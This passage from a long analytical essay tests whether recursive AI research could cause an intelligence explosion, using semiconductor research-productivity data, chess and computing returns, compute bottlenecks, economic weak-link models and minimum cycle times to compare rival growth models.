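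But spending could not have grown as fast as density, however it is counted, so r stays above 1. To bring r down to 1, a budget of $10 million in 1971 would have had to reach about $30 trillion by 2014, more than the annual output of the United States.

Chipmakers don't pay for ideas from other fields, such as an advance in materials science that might lead to a better chip, so these budgets don't include them. Bloom and colleagues point out that such spillovers raise measured research productivity, so they can't by themselves explain why it fell. Spillovers could explain part of the fall if they had been larger in the 1970s than later, but the economists knew of no evidence for that, and that pattern would imply a higher r anyway.

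A sceptic needs outside help to have grown over time and concealed how hard chips were becoming to improve. To bring r down to 1, that help would have had to raise chip researchers' productivity by a further 28 per cent or so every year. Research in general grew much more slowly. Bloom and colleagues find that research effort across the American economy rose by only 4.3 per cent a year from the 1930s onwards, slower than in semiconductors.

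### Were the computers doing the research?

The computers that engineers use to design chips are one input that did grow as fast as the chips. Tim Tyler objected for this reason that Moore's law is already recursive. Dividing research spending by wages hides almost all of this growth. A workstation that costs as much as a month of an engineer's time counts as one month of effort in any year, even if it is thousands of times faster than the model it replaced.

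How far this lowers r depends on how much a better computer raises an engineer's output. If each doubling of computing power raised output by 41 per cent, total research input would have grown by about 24 per cent a year and r would be 1.4. For r to fall to 1, each doubling would have to raise output by about 75 per cent.

| What counts as research input | Rise, 1971 to 2014 | Growth per year | Implied r |
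|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow count of semiconductor research | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7 |
| Baseline of Bloom and colleagues | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5 |
| Broad count, with less weight on conglomerates and newer firms | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel and AMD only | 352-fold | 13.6% | 2.5 |
| Baseline, if doubling computing power adds 41% to an engineer's output | About 30,000-fold | 24% | 1.4 |
| Baseline, if doubling computing power doubles an engineer's output | About 50 million-fold | 42% | 0.8 |

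The rises and growth rates in the first four rows come from Bloom and colleagues, and the rest is arithmetic on their figures.

Digital researchers would have faster tools as well as faster minds, but the two speedups don't multiply. If chips run both the researcher and its design software twice as fast, the software does the same amount of work as before in each hour the researcher experiences. Total effort still rises in proportion to chip speed, so the threshold for acceleration stays at r = 1.

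In a 2008 reply, Yudkowsky asked how Intel would cope with machines from 1998. His question can be used to test these numbers. Ten years is about five doublings of density. If r were 1, engineers who went back to ten-year-old computers would work about 16 times more slowly, and their next doubling would take more than 30 years instead of two. Yudkowsky guessed that the delay would be about a month. If he was right, each doubling of computing power adds only about 1 per cent to an engineer's output, and r stays just under 5.

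By 2013 he had acknowledged that computers were indispensable. He noted in a footnote to his report that the largest Core i7 processor had over two billion transistors and that engineering at this scale requires computer assistance. This is compatible with his guess, since engineers who can't work without computers may still gain little from slightly faster ones.

By contrast, the estimate from Jed, the commenter who had worked at Intel, implies that the gain in chip design is more than proportional to computing power. If that were true of all chip research, r would be below 1 and the repaired argument would fail. But he excluded manufacturing processes, which determine the transistor density that Bloom and colleagues measured.

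His estimate is harder to dismiss for the overall performance of computers, which also depends on design. If design and manufacturing research contributed equally to progress, and he was right about both, r would be close to 1. Both he and Yudkowsky were estimating the effect of a change that Intel had never tried, and their answers differ enough that chip research would accelerate under one but not the other.

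## Do exponentially better chips mean exponentially more thinking?

The basic loop equation assumes that doubling chip speed doubles the amount of research done in a year. If extra computing power adds much less research than that, AI researchers could run on exponentially improving chips without causing an intelligence explosion.

Transistor counts and operations per dollar both grew exponentially. But an intelligence explosion would depend on feeding machines' useful intellectual work back into research, and nobody has a comparable record of how that work has grown. A sceptic can therefore accept Moore's law and still doubt that machines' capacity for useful thought grew exponentially.

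### Linear gains from exponential computing

The computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to make this case in a 2018 blog post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. A chess player whose Elo rating is 100 points above an opponent's should win about 64 per cent of the time. The ratings of chess programs rose in an almost straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the performance of algorithms both grew exponentially. Felten finds it "very plausible" that designing better machines has similar diminishing returns, though he says nobody can know for sure.

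Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found roughly the same pattern in five fields.

| Field | Gain associated with ten times the computing power | Share of variation that computing power explains |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts three days ahead | Average error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
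| Predicting how proteins fold | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| BP's exploratory offshore drilling | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

Chess and weather forecasting show why more computation brings such small gains. If each player has ten possible moves each turn, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million. Doubling the resolution of a weather model takes about eight times as much computation.

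The evidence is uneven. The protein result rests on five data points. The drilling result rests on one company, because the economists rejected the data for three others. Algorithms also improved alongside hardware, so a correlation between computing power and chess ratings partly reflects the better algorithms. Yudkowsky notes that IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, had a rating of about 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power.

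Some sceptics generalize the pattern into a law that every doubling of resources brings the same improvement. A second day's work on a program noticeably improves it, and so does a second year's, but a 366th day's does not. They see the same rule in animal brains, from worms with hundreds of neurons to vertebrates with billions.

Yudkowsky points out that human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees', which counts against any model in which linear gains in thought always require exponentially more hardware. He concedes that better algorithms probably explain most of the difference in thinking, so the comparison is weak evidence about hardware alone. Sceptics answer that evolution added one missing ability, symbolic thought, to a brain that was already highly developed. Yudkowsky accepts that such one-off gains happen but doubts that they are all in the past.

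### The loop with logarithmic returns

Suppose AI researchers initially do as much research as the human engineers they replace, and each doubling of computing power adds that same amount. Their output then rises as 1, 2, 3, 4 instead of 1, 2, 4, 8, so it grows with the logarithm of computing power.

If every doubling of chip performance takes the same amount of research and the first takes 24 months, the next three take 12, 8 and 6 months. With logarithmic returns, doublings still speed up, but their times add up without limit, so performance doesn't become infinite in a finite time as it does in Yudkowsky's original series.

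The historical estimate from Bloom and colleagues changes this result, because it implies that each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the last. With this increase included, the doubling time shrinks to a little under eight months by about the seventh doubling, then lengthens, passing 24 months at about the 25th. The first thousandfold improvement takes just under nine years instead of 20, so progress speeds up a lot for a while, but this does not lead to a lasting explosion. If each doubling of computing power added only a tenth of the original research output, even the second doubling would take about 25 months and progress would slow from the start.

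A model in which computing power converts poorly into thought fits the history of chips as well as the explosive model does. Human engineers did not run on the chips they designed, so the poor conversion hardly affected them. The difficulty of improving chips rises gently enough in this model to pass Yudkowsky's test, and the poor conversion prevents the explosion.

Felten reaches a similar result with a simpler equation. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then after a long time T it has grown in proportion to T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. His equation also implies that designers of fixed ability would improve machines by the same amount every year. If "intelligence" means computing power, the history of chips rules that out, even after allowing for the growth in research effort. But his conclusion holds even with the historical difficulty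 curve. Computing power then grows roughly as the fifth power of T log T, and its percentage growth still falls towards zero.

In Yudkowsky's own version of the "fizzle", improvement stops much sooner. An AI does an amount of work *w* to improve itself and gets back log(*w*), which it reinvests to get log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on. With natural logarithms and a *w* of 1,000, the first two results are 6.908 and 6.915, and later ones hardly change. The sequence stalls because it counts only the initial work plus the latest return. An AI that keeps working every year, as in Felten's equation, continues to improve slowly.

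### Has science already run the experiment?

François Chollet, who created the Keras deep-learning library, extended the argument from chess to science in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He wrote that science may be the closest thing to a self-improving AI that anyone can observe, because its discoveries help later scientists make more. Yet he considers its progress "measurably linear" and argues, for instance, that physics advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000.

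This turns retrodiction against the explosion. If feeding results back into research were enough to cause runaway growth, science should already have run away.

The 2017 essay builds on an argument from *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012), which estimated that the number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years during the twentieth century. To explain why progress was only linear, Chollet simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one at a time, and each chose the set of discoveries with the most impact that their limited effort allowed. On average, the first researcher achieved 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

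The decline follows from the model's assumptions, since the pool of discoveries is finite and the first researchers take those that yield the most for their effort. Chollet says that he had no data for the distributions he chose, and that an unlimited pool would make progress proportional to effort. He accepts that new fields refill the pool, but argues that finding them gets harder in the same way.

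His rule that exponentially growing resources produce linear progress applies to understanding and "real impact". It would be plainly false for transistor counts. He rejects patent counts because they mostly reflect how many people work in a field, which is a fair objection. But his alternative is an overall impression of how far physics or mathematics has come, and another physicist could weigh the two half-centuries differently.

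Chollet's 2017 essay claimed that recursively self-improving systems cannot achieve exponential progress in practice. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky replied that a graph of world economic output refutes this. The graph refutes the general claim, but it is much weaker evidence about science, because a growing research workforce can keep output rising exponentially even if ideas become much harder to find.

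Exponential growth in world output may be compatible with linear scientific progress. If scientists produce the same number of useful ideas every year and each idea raises output by the same percentage, output grows exponentially while the total number of ideas grows linearly. Chollet could be counting the ideas while Yudkowsky measures their effect on output.

Yudkowsky's point about human brains is stronger. He observed in 2013 that people with essentially the same brain design produced all the technological progress in recorded history. In the reply he adds that brains don't scale to hold everything a field knows, and that each new person has to learn it from scratch. People built better tools and trained more scientists, but they never made scientists' brains larger or faster. The history of science is therefore not a direct test of what happens when research improves the researchers.

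The history of computing does test what happens when the number of researchers rises, and here Yudkowsky partly concedes the point. He writes of linear progress in science, "I broadly agree with respect to recent history", but he mostly blames bureaucracies, which he would not expect to hamper a single unified AI. He also allows that physics may be running out of discoveries. If bureaucracy is to blame, the slow returns are little evidence of how hard the problems are, but if discoveries are running out, a unified AI would face the same shortage. He offers no evidence that bureaucracy is the larger cause, and chipmakers have bureaucracies too.

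Suppose Chollet is right that progress has been linear despite exponentially growing effort, and that the cause is research getting harder. Then each tenfold rise in the total research ever done brings another 50 years' worth of progress. If the existing scientists suddenly worked 1,000 times as fast, and their experiments kept up, the first year would bring about 84 years' worth of progress at the old pace. The next nine years would bring only about 50 more. Logarithmic returns would therefore allow an enormous burst of progress but not a sustained explosion.

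### More copies and faster minds

Chess ratings show how much extra computing power improves play within the time allowed for a game. A program on a chip ten times as fast can look further ahead before each move and gain a couple of hundred rating points. It can instead play as well as before in a tenth of the time, or play ten games at once at its old strength.

AI researchers could use extra computing power in the same ways. Ten copies of a researcher do ten researcher-years of work in a year, just as ten equally able employees would. Bloom and colleagues also counted research effort in researchers, so their estimate of r already allows for harder problems and any overlap in researchers' work. Taking the logarithm of the number of copies would count those diminishing returns twice.

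Raw speed is also the right measure for an AI researcher that thinks faster, as long as the work divides well among processor cores and nothing outside the chip slows the researcher down.

Yudkowsky expects faster minds to be worth more than additional minds because much research has to happen in sequence. A fast processor can do the work of several slow ones, but the reverse isn't always true. His reply to Chollet also cites Kasparov's game against "The World", in which he beat thousands of players who coordinated through an online forum. The example shows how badly human groups can combine their thinking. It also weakens the case for running many copies of an AI researcher, unless the copies can share what they know much better than people on a forum.

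Diminishing returns to larger minds don't limit the feedback loop. An AI with ten times as much computing power could build one bigger mind, speed up the one it has or run ten copies of it, and it would presumably choose whatever helped most. Even if a mind's output grew only logarithmically with its size, running more copies could still raise total output in proportion to computing power.

This reasoning assumes an AI that can already do a researcher's job at an affordable cost. Felten's doubt matters more for the intelligence explosion Good described, in which each machine designs a smarter one. In *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper, Harris uses Thompson and colleagues' results to argue against that version. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and Harris infers that intelligence grew much more slowly. That is probably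 true of how well a program can do a single task, but it doesn't limit how many copies of a finished program a chip can run.

Yudkowsky still expects much less from computers that only assist researchers. In the 2017 reply, he guesses that giving AI researchers at the time processors 1,000 times as fast would speed up progress at most fivefold. If the researchers' own brains ran 1,000 times as fast, he would expect a speedup of perhaps 50-fold, even after some loss from having to run smaller experiments.

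### Why a different scale settles nothing

Felten calls the Elo scale "the natural measure" of skill at chess. It is natural for comparing players, but the odds it predicts grow exponentially with the difference in rating. By the standard Elo formula, a lead of 242 points means an expected score of about 80 per cent, or odds of roughly four to one. The effect of ten times the computing power can therefore be described either as a fixed gain of 242 Elo points or as a roughly fourfold increase in the odds.

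The same problem appears in the work of Thompson and colleagues. They also fitted a power law, in which a tenfold rise in computing power multiplies performance by a constant factor, and it fitted about as well overall. The exponents are small, from about 0.02 for some weather forecasts to 0.11 for BP's drilling. For Elo ratings, the exponent has no clear meaning, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would change it without changing the predicted result of any game.

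If someone assumes that research output behaves like one of these scores, the choice of scale can determine whether the loop explodes. In the table's calculations, chips initially double every 24 months and researchers benefit from every improvement immediately.

| Effect of ten times the computing power on research output | If every doubling of chip performance takes the same research | If every doubling takes 14% more than the last |
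|---|---|---|
| Adds a fixed amount | Growth accelerates but never becomes infinite | Growth eventually slows towards zero |
| Raises it by 12% (exponent 0.05) | Infinite after about 58 years | Growth slows towards zero |
| Multiplies it by 4, like the odds in chess | Infinite after about 5 years | Infinite after about 7 years |
| Multiplies it by 10, like perfect copies or faster minds | Infinite after about 3 years | Infinite after about 3.6 years |

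Logarithmic returns and a very small exponent look almost identical in the data, but they produce different results in Yudkowsky's original model, where any positive exponent eventually leads to infinity. Once the model includes the historical rise in difficulty, growth accelerates only if ten times the computing power raises research output by more than about 60 per cent.

Relabelling the axis cannot supply that figure. In the example where successive doublings arrive after 24, 12, eight and six months, a graph of computing power shows a rising percentage growth rate. Relabelling the axis as research output, which goes up by one unit at each doubling, makes the growth rate nearly constant, but the chips and their arrival dates stay the same.

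Each version of the argument therefore needs its own measure. The version with faster-thinking researchers depends on how quickly a chip can run one mind, and the version with copies depends on how many minds a given budget can run. Transistor counts are only a rough guide to either. The version with smarter machines would require measuring how much more chip progress a year of their research produces than a year of their predecessors' research. Felten's chess ratings, Chollet's half-centuries of physics and Moore's law do not measure that.

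## Which models fit the record and still predict no explosion?

Besides thinking, better chips require laboratories and factories, supplies from the rest of the economy, time, and room for improvement. A model can make any of these the limiting factor and still keep the gentle difficulty curve that fits the history of chips, with r at about 5. The 2013 argument addresses steep regular curves, so it does not apply to most models of this kind. But several of these models only delay an explosion or limit its speed.

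### Research that needs equipment

Bloom and colleagues added up research budgets and treated the total as a single quantity, effort. But a budget pays for both engineers and physical inputs such as instruments, materials and machine time, and neither is much use without the other.

In the extreme case, effort equals the smaller of labour and equipment. Suppose that both grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, the rise that Bloom and colleagues found for effort as a whole. Effort then also grew 18-fold, so the model accounts for the three-million-fold rise in chip density as well as a model without equipment does. If AI then did 1,000 times as much thinking with the same equipment, neither effort nor the pace of progress would change.

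If equipment kept growing at its old rate of 6.8 per cent a year, density would keep doubling every two years, no matter how fast researchers thought. Kurzweil's chart, which extended Moore's law without a break past the arrival of superhuman machines, would then be right, but for a different reason than he gave.

Most real cases are less rigid. Economists describe them with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how readily one input replaces another. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of equipment, a firm that minimises its costs raises its equipment per worker by σ per cent. The usual formula, with K for equipment and L for labour, is

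effort = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The constant γ (gamma) is the weight of equipment. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and more labour can raise effort without limit. When σ is below 1, they are complements. The exponent ρ is then negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and effort approaches a fixed multiple of K. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which has no ceiling.)

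The table applies the formula to a laboratory where equipment and labour have equal weight and both start at 1.

| σ | Effort after labour grows 1,000-fold | Most that extra labour can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 266 | No limit |

A σ below 1 therefore rules out unlimited growth in effort from thinking alone, but a σ of 0.9 still allows a very large speed-up. Progress stays near its old pace only if σ is well below 0.9. Every row of the table fits the illustrative history equally well, because if both inputs grow 18-fold, effort does too, whatever σ is.

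### Yudkowsky's own doubts about speed

The 2013 argument does not rule out this kind of model. It assumes that faster engineers make chips improve faster, which is true only while engineering is the bottleneck. Yudkowsky discusses this objection at some length in his report.

He concedes that instruments and manipulators have improved more slowly than computers. If those trends continued, researchers who ran on ever faster chips would soon be waiting for clumsy robotic hands to finish their experiments. High-energy physicists already wait for particle accelerators, and astronomers who thought twice as fast would still be short of telescope time. By contrast, mathematicians need almost nothing except thought.

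He replies that most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep. If equipment were the scarce input, laboratories wouldn't leave it idle, and observatories don't leave theirs idle. He adds that people have had little reason to build faster instruments while slow human brains limited the pace of research. If instruments became the limit, people would invest in improving them.

The closed laboratories are good evidence that somewhat faster researchers would get more done, but they are little evidence of what researchers 1,000 times as fast would do. A laboratory that uses its instruments eight hours a day can triple their use by running around the clock, but after that it has to buy more instruments.

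Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that investment in the bottleneck might not remove it quickly, because building instruments takes longer than rewriting a program. He compares this delay to the late release of a small share of uranium's neutrons, which kept the first nuclear pile's reaction growing slowly enough to control.

He answers that a mind able to work out protein structures by thought alone might soon have molecular nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom), and with it much faster tools. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since become very good at predicting protein structures, but molecular nanotechnology did not follow soon after. This is only weak evidence for the bottleneck, because AlphaFold is a specialised program that can't go on to design the machines.

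### Is computing power the bottleneck in AI research?

By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected Moore's law to matter much in an intelligence explosion. He thought an AI would first improve its own algorithms and spread onto existing hardware, because new chip factories take so long to build. This route doesn't require new factories, but AI researchers still have to test their ideas, and experiments on AI systems use a lot of computing power.

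Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for this kind of research. Their model resembles the one for chips, but the technology is the quality of AI algorithms, and research effort combines labour with the computing power available for experiments. They suppose that someone invents an AI that can fully replace a human researcher. Better algorithms then let a fixed supply of chips run more copies of it, so research labour grows with algorithm quality.

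What an explosion requires in this model depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, as in the case without equipment.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight of labour must be above 1. With equal weights, r has to be above 2.
- If σ is below 1, each further percentage gain in algorithm quality must take less research than the last.

Whitfill and Wu find the last requirement fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then produce an explosion without help from AI. Thus, unless computing power has a weight of 0.8 or higher, an r of 5, like the one for chips, easily meets the condition for an explosion if σ is 1 or more, but not if σ is even slightly below 1. A σ slightly below 1 may not make a visible difference for a long time, because growth with a σ of 0.9 looks much like growth with a σ of 1 until effort gets close to its ceiling.

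To estimate σ, the two economists looked at how AI companies responded as computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If a company minimises its costs, σ can be calculated from how much it increases its research computing per employee in response. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and assumed that AI itself had contributed nothing to research in those years.

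The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour is 2.58. Computing per employee rose by a much larger proportion than relative prices changed, which makes computing and labour strong substitutes. On this estimate, the bottleneck would not prevent an explosion.

But leading models take far more computing power to train than they did a decade ago, and an experiment on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one. So the economists also tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to full size. They measured the number of such experiments as research computing divided by the computing power used to train models. Training runs grew so quickly that each full-sized experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing became cheaper. In this version the estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but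 the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right gloves.

The same 27 observations therefore place AI research on either side of the threshold, depending on the version of the model. Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is right. The baseline has the better data. But if it described research correctly, accounting for the size of training runs should have left the estimate unchanged, and the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero.

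The data on research computing are the weakest part of the study. No company publishes the figures, so the economists took a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research computing for every three on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of full-sized experiments, which is why they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". Once the calculation controls for training computing, only changes in headcount determine σ. The headcounts include operations and product staff, and many wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

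Most of their checks left the two estimates on opposite sides of 1. For example, the baseline estimate was 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and 2.30 with DeepMind alone. One change in how they calculated the price of computing lowered the baseline estimate to 0.89. They call that result qualitatively similar, but it is below 1. It is close enough to 1 that sampling error could explain the difference. Even a σ of 0.89 would be a loose bottleneck, because with equal weights, extra labour alone could still raise effort about 300-fold.

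Smaller experiments are another way around the limit in the version with full-sized experiments. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they can run 1,000 experiments with the compute needed for one. A fixed advantage like this raises the limit only once, but the limit would keep rising if AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small experiments.

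### Weak links in the wider economy

Complementary inputs can also limit the economy as a whole. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as many essential tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3. The paper calls these tasks "weak links" because output can't exceed what the scarcest one allows. Within each task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, and firms switch to machines once machines become cheaper.

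Static examples show how tight the limit is. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American output. If machines could do all of its tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed, output would rise by about 2 per cent with a σ of 0.5, and by less with a σ of 0.3. Doing the same for all paid thinking tasks, which the economists put at a third of output, would raise it by about 18 per cent. This result depends heavily on σ, since at 0.75 output would more than triple.

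They try to match American growth from 1950 to 2023. They find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, private business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth, even with existing machines still improving, because the tasks left to people would have held growth back.

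The economists then add research to the model and run it forward. Automation produces more ideas, which produce more automation, so growth accelerates. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of private business, annual growth rises only from 2 per cent to 2.5 per cent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are just 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 per cent.

In a faster scenario, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030, approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and becomes infinite around 2060. This scenario doesn't fit the recent record, and the economists didn't intend it to. They assume that AI breaks with the past, so growth starts at 4.2 per cent a year in 2020, about twice the actual rate.

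The slow scenario fits the record, but even it rules out an explosion only if machines never take over every task. If they eventually do, growth explodes in this scenario too, but much later. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls towards 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve. If people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, growth slowly climbs towards 19 per cent a year. The three paths are practically the same for the next 75 years.

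The slow scenario is also close to the threshold for explosive growth. In the in-between case, growth explodes if the strength of the whole feedback loop, from ideas to automation to output and back to ideas, is above 1. The calculated strength is 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. A slightly faster rate of past automation would raise the private business figure above 1.

That rate is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti obtained it by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one at various dates, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate was half as high, the estimated advantage of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. These figures come from version 0.4 of the paper, dated 29 March 2026, in which they warn that the numbers may change.

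Like Yudkowsky's 2013 argument, this model predicts explosive growth once machines do all the research. The main difference is when that happens, because machines must first take over every last task. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example of a remaining task. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Growth speeds up substantially only when machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks.

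The model may underestimate how quickly AI research can be automated. In the model, ideas are made from the same goods as everything else, so research can't be automated sooner than nursing or building. But much AI research is done on computers, and machines may take over that work sooner. An intelligence explosion could also begin without raising national income much. If infinitely productive software adds only 2 per cent to output, as in the software example, slow growth in output is poor evidence of slow progress in software.

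Other forecasters dispute the timing. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier and so forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post prompted by a talk by Jones. The post gives 13 per cent as Jones's fastest scenario for that year, rather than the nearly 10 per cent in the March version. A literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks quickly enough.

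### A minimum time for each cycle

Ord expects each trip round the feedback loop to have a minimum generation time, which would keep growth finite. The longer this minimum is, the more it would slow growth.

The feedback loops that could drive AI progress run at very different speeds. Ord roughly estimates that it takes decades to design a successor to EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. He estimates months for a better method of pretraining, the long first stage of training an AI model, and as little as seconds for rewriting the software around a finished model. But the fastest loops affect only a small part of the process, so he expects them to run out of improvements unless the slower ones advance too.

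Ord describes how an explosion might unfold if there is a limit to how short each cycle of improvement can get. Human researchers first produce steady exponential growth. As AI takes over, the cycles get shorter and the growth rate climbs. When the cycles reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, growth levels off as the technology nears its limits. Ord thinks this pattern quite plausible if each cycle improves the system by a fixed percentage. If that percentage rises from cycle to cycle, growth keeps accelerating. If each cycle adds only a fixed amount, growth ends up linear.

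The model fits the history of chips if the minimum time for a doubling is two years or less, because human engineers doubled density about every two years. If the minimum is one year, AI researchers would reach that pace after two doublings and then stay there, improving chips 1,000-fold per decade instead of 32-fold. That would be a large but one-time speedup. If the minimum is two years, progress would not speed up at all, and chipmakers would have been hiring just enough extra researchers to finish each generation in the shortest possible time.

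Yudkowsky's observation about Intel bears on how close the industry was to such a minimum. Intel spent about 17 per cent of its sales on research and could have paid to double its research staff, but it did not do so to bring out new chips twice as fast. He infers that many discoveries have to come one after another. Faster minds would shorten the wait if it is for thought, but not if it is for factories and experiments, and Intel's hiring is consistent with both. He also notes Carl Shulman's suggestion that Intel may have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

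This model is mostly compatible with the 2013 argument. Any minimum rules out reaching infinity after 36 months, but the model contradicts the argument's forecast of a new, faster trend only if the minimum is close to two years.

A steady but faster trend could still be dangerous. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would produce a decade's worth of progress at the human pace every year. He suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report how long their cycles take, which would show whether cycle times were approaching a minimum.

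### A curve that steepens later

All the models so far leave the difficulty curve unchanged. The remaining option is a curve that turns steep just as AI starts doing research, which Yudkowsky calls a "miraculous irregularity". It fits the record by construction, because the record ends before the change.

The break would have to abruptly raise the extra research needed for each successive doubling from about 14 per cent to at least 100 per cent. Nothing like that happened in the roughly 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. If such a break were equally likely to come at any of the next 20 doublings, the chance that it came during the one in which AI took over would be one in 20. Unless there is a reason for the break to come then, the objection that the model relies on coincidence is strong.

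A limit to miniaturisation is different because its cause is physical and doesn't depend on AI. Transistors are made of atoms, so they can't shrink forever. The stall in clock speeds and the slowdown of the mid-2010s both began before AI did a large share of chip research.

The limit on shrinking transistors and the arrival of AI researchers may have a common cause. An AI that can do research probably needs a great deal of computing power, and engineers supplied that power largely by making transistors smaller, which left less room for further shrinking. If so, AI researchers might well arrive when chips are close to their limit, and the timing would not be a coincidence.

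Yudkowsky expects AI to gain a "bonanza" before it reaches any such limit, and the size of that bonanza depends on how far away the limit is. The table uses the earlier series for researchers who run on their own chips, in which the first doubling takes 24 months and each later doubling requires 14 per cent more work.

| Improvement left before the limit | Time at the old trend | Time when researchers run on the chips |
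|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 6 years | 3.8 years |
| 32-fold | 10 years | 4.4 years |
| About 1,000-fold | 20 years | 4.7 years |
| About a million-fold | 40 years | 4.7 years |

If a millionfold improvement is left, the limit would end an explosion but not prevent it. The reply is much weaker if only an eightfold improvement is left, because the researchers would save about two years before reaching the limit.

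A limit on shrinking transistors also wouldn't rule out other ways to improve AI. Ord notes that the best possible silicon chip may perform far below what physics allows, and that the best possible neural network may make poor use of the chip it runs on. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain gives off about a million times as much heat per operation as thermodynamics requires at room temperature, so a very different kind of computer might have a lot of room to improve. Engineers have changed technologies before, replacing mechanical calculators with electronics. An AI that can no longer get denser chips can still buy more of them or improve its software.

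Software may have ceilings too. Ord mentions missing training data, especially on things people rarely put into words, and flaws in the first AI that its successors can't overcome. Either could stop progress well below the limits of physics. So far these are only possibilities, with no estimate of when or at what level progress would stop, whereas measurements already show the trouble with shrinking transistors.

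### Which model assumes the least?

Of the models that rule out an infinite speed-up, one with a minimum cycle time assumes the least beyond the historical record, since it needs only one step that machines can't shorten indefinitely. To rule out a large speed-up, the minimum must also be close to two years, and the history of chips doesn't show that engineers were ever close to the minimum.

A model with a physical limit on hardware needs somewhat stronger assumptions. The slowdown of recent years supports it, but the sceptic must assume that the limit is only a few doublings away and that better software, more chips or another technology won't make up for it.

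Complementary inputs could restrain progress much earlier. For that to happen, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and equipment (σ) would have to stay well below 1 even after thinking had grown 1,000-fold relative to equipment, which is far outside the range Whitfill and Wu observed. AI would also have to be unable to multiply equipment quickly. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ conflict, so this is a serious possibility with little evidence for it yet.

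Weak links in the whole economy can delay an explosion only if σ is low across all tasks and machines automate research no faster than other work. They can prevent one permanently only if there are also some tasks that machines will never do. The evidence for delay is better than that for a permanent barrier, because the past shows which tasks firms have not yet automated but can't show which ones they never will.

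The last candidate is a model with an unexplained break in the difficulty curve. The record shows no sign of such a break, and anyone who uses the model has to assume the break's size and date.

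## Can past data tell rival models apart?

Past data can separate two growth models only if the models make different predictions about the past. Many accounts of the history of chips make similar predictions, because calendar time, research staff, factories and production experience all increased fairly steadily over the same decades. A model based on almost any of these as the cause of progress can fit the record about equally well.

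In the simplest example, which *Sustained Strong Recursion* concedes, past measurements fit exponential growth in calendar time and in researchers' time equally well. Only a period in which researchers' time ran faster or slower than calendar time could separate the two models. The speed of thought has never provided such a period, because human neurons haven't become faster. The amount of research does vary, however, since firms hire and cut back. Progress should slow down when research effort stops growing if it depends on the total work done, while hiring shouldn't matter if progress depends on the date.

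Even then, the difference would take years to show. Suppose research effort had been growing by 7 per cent a year and chip density by 35 per cent, roughly the historical rates, and chipmakers then held their effort constant. With r at 5, density would grow 1.93-fold over the next two years, compared with 2.01-fold on the calendar trend. Over ten years, it would grow 14-fold instead of 33-fold.

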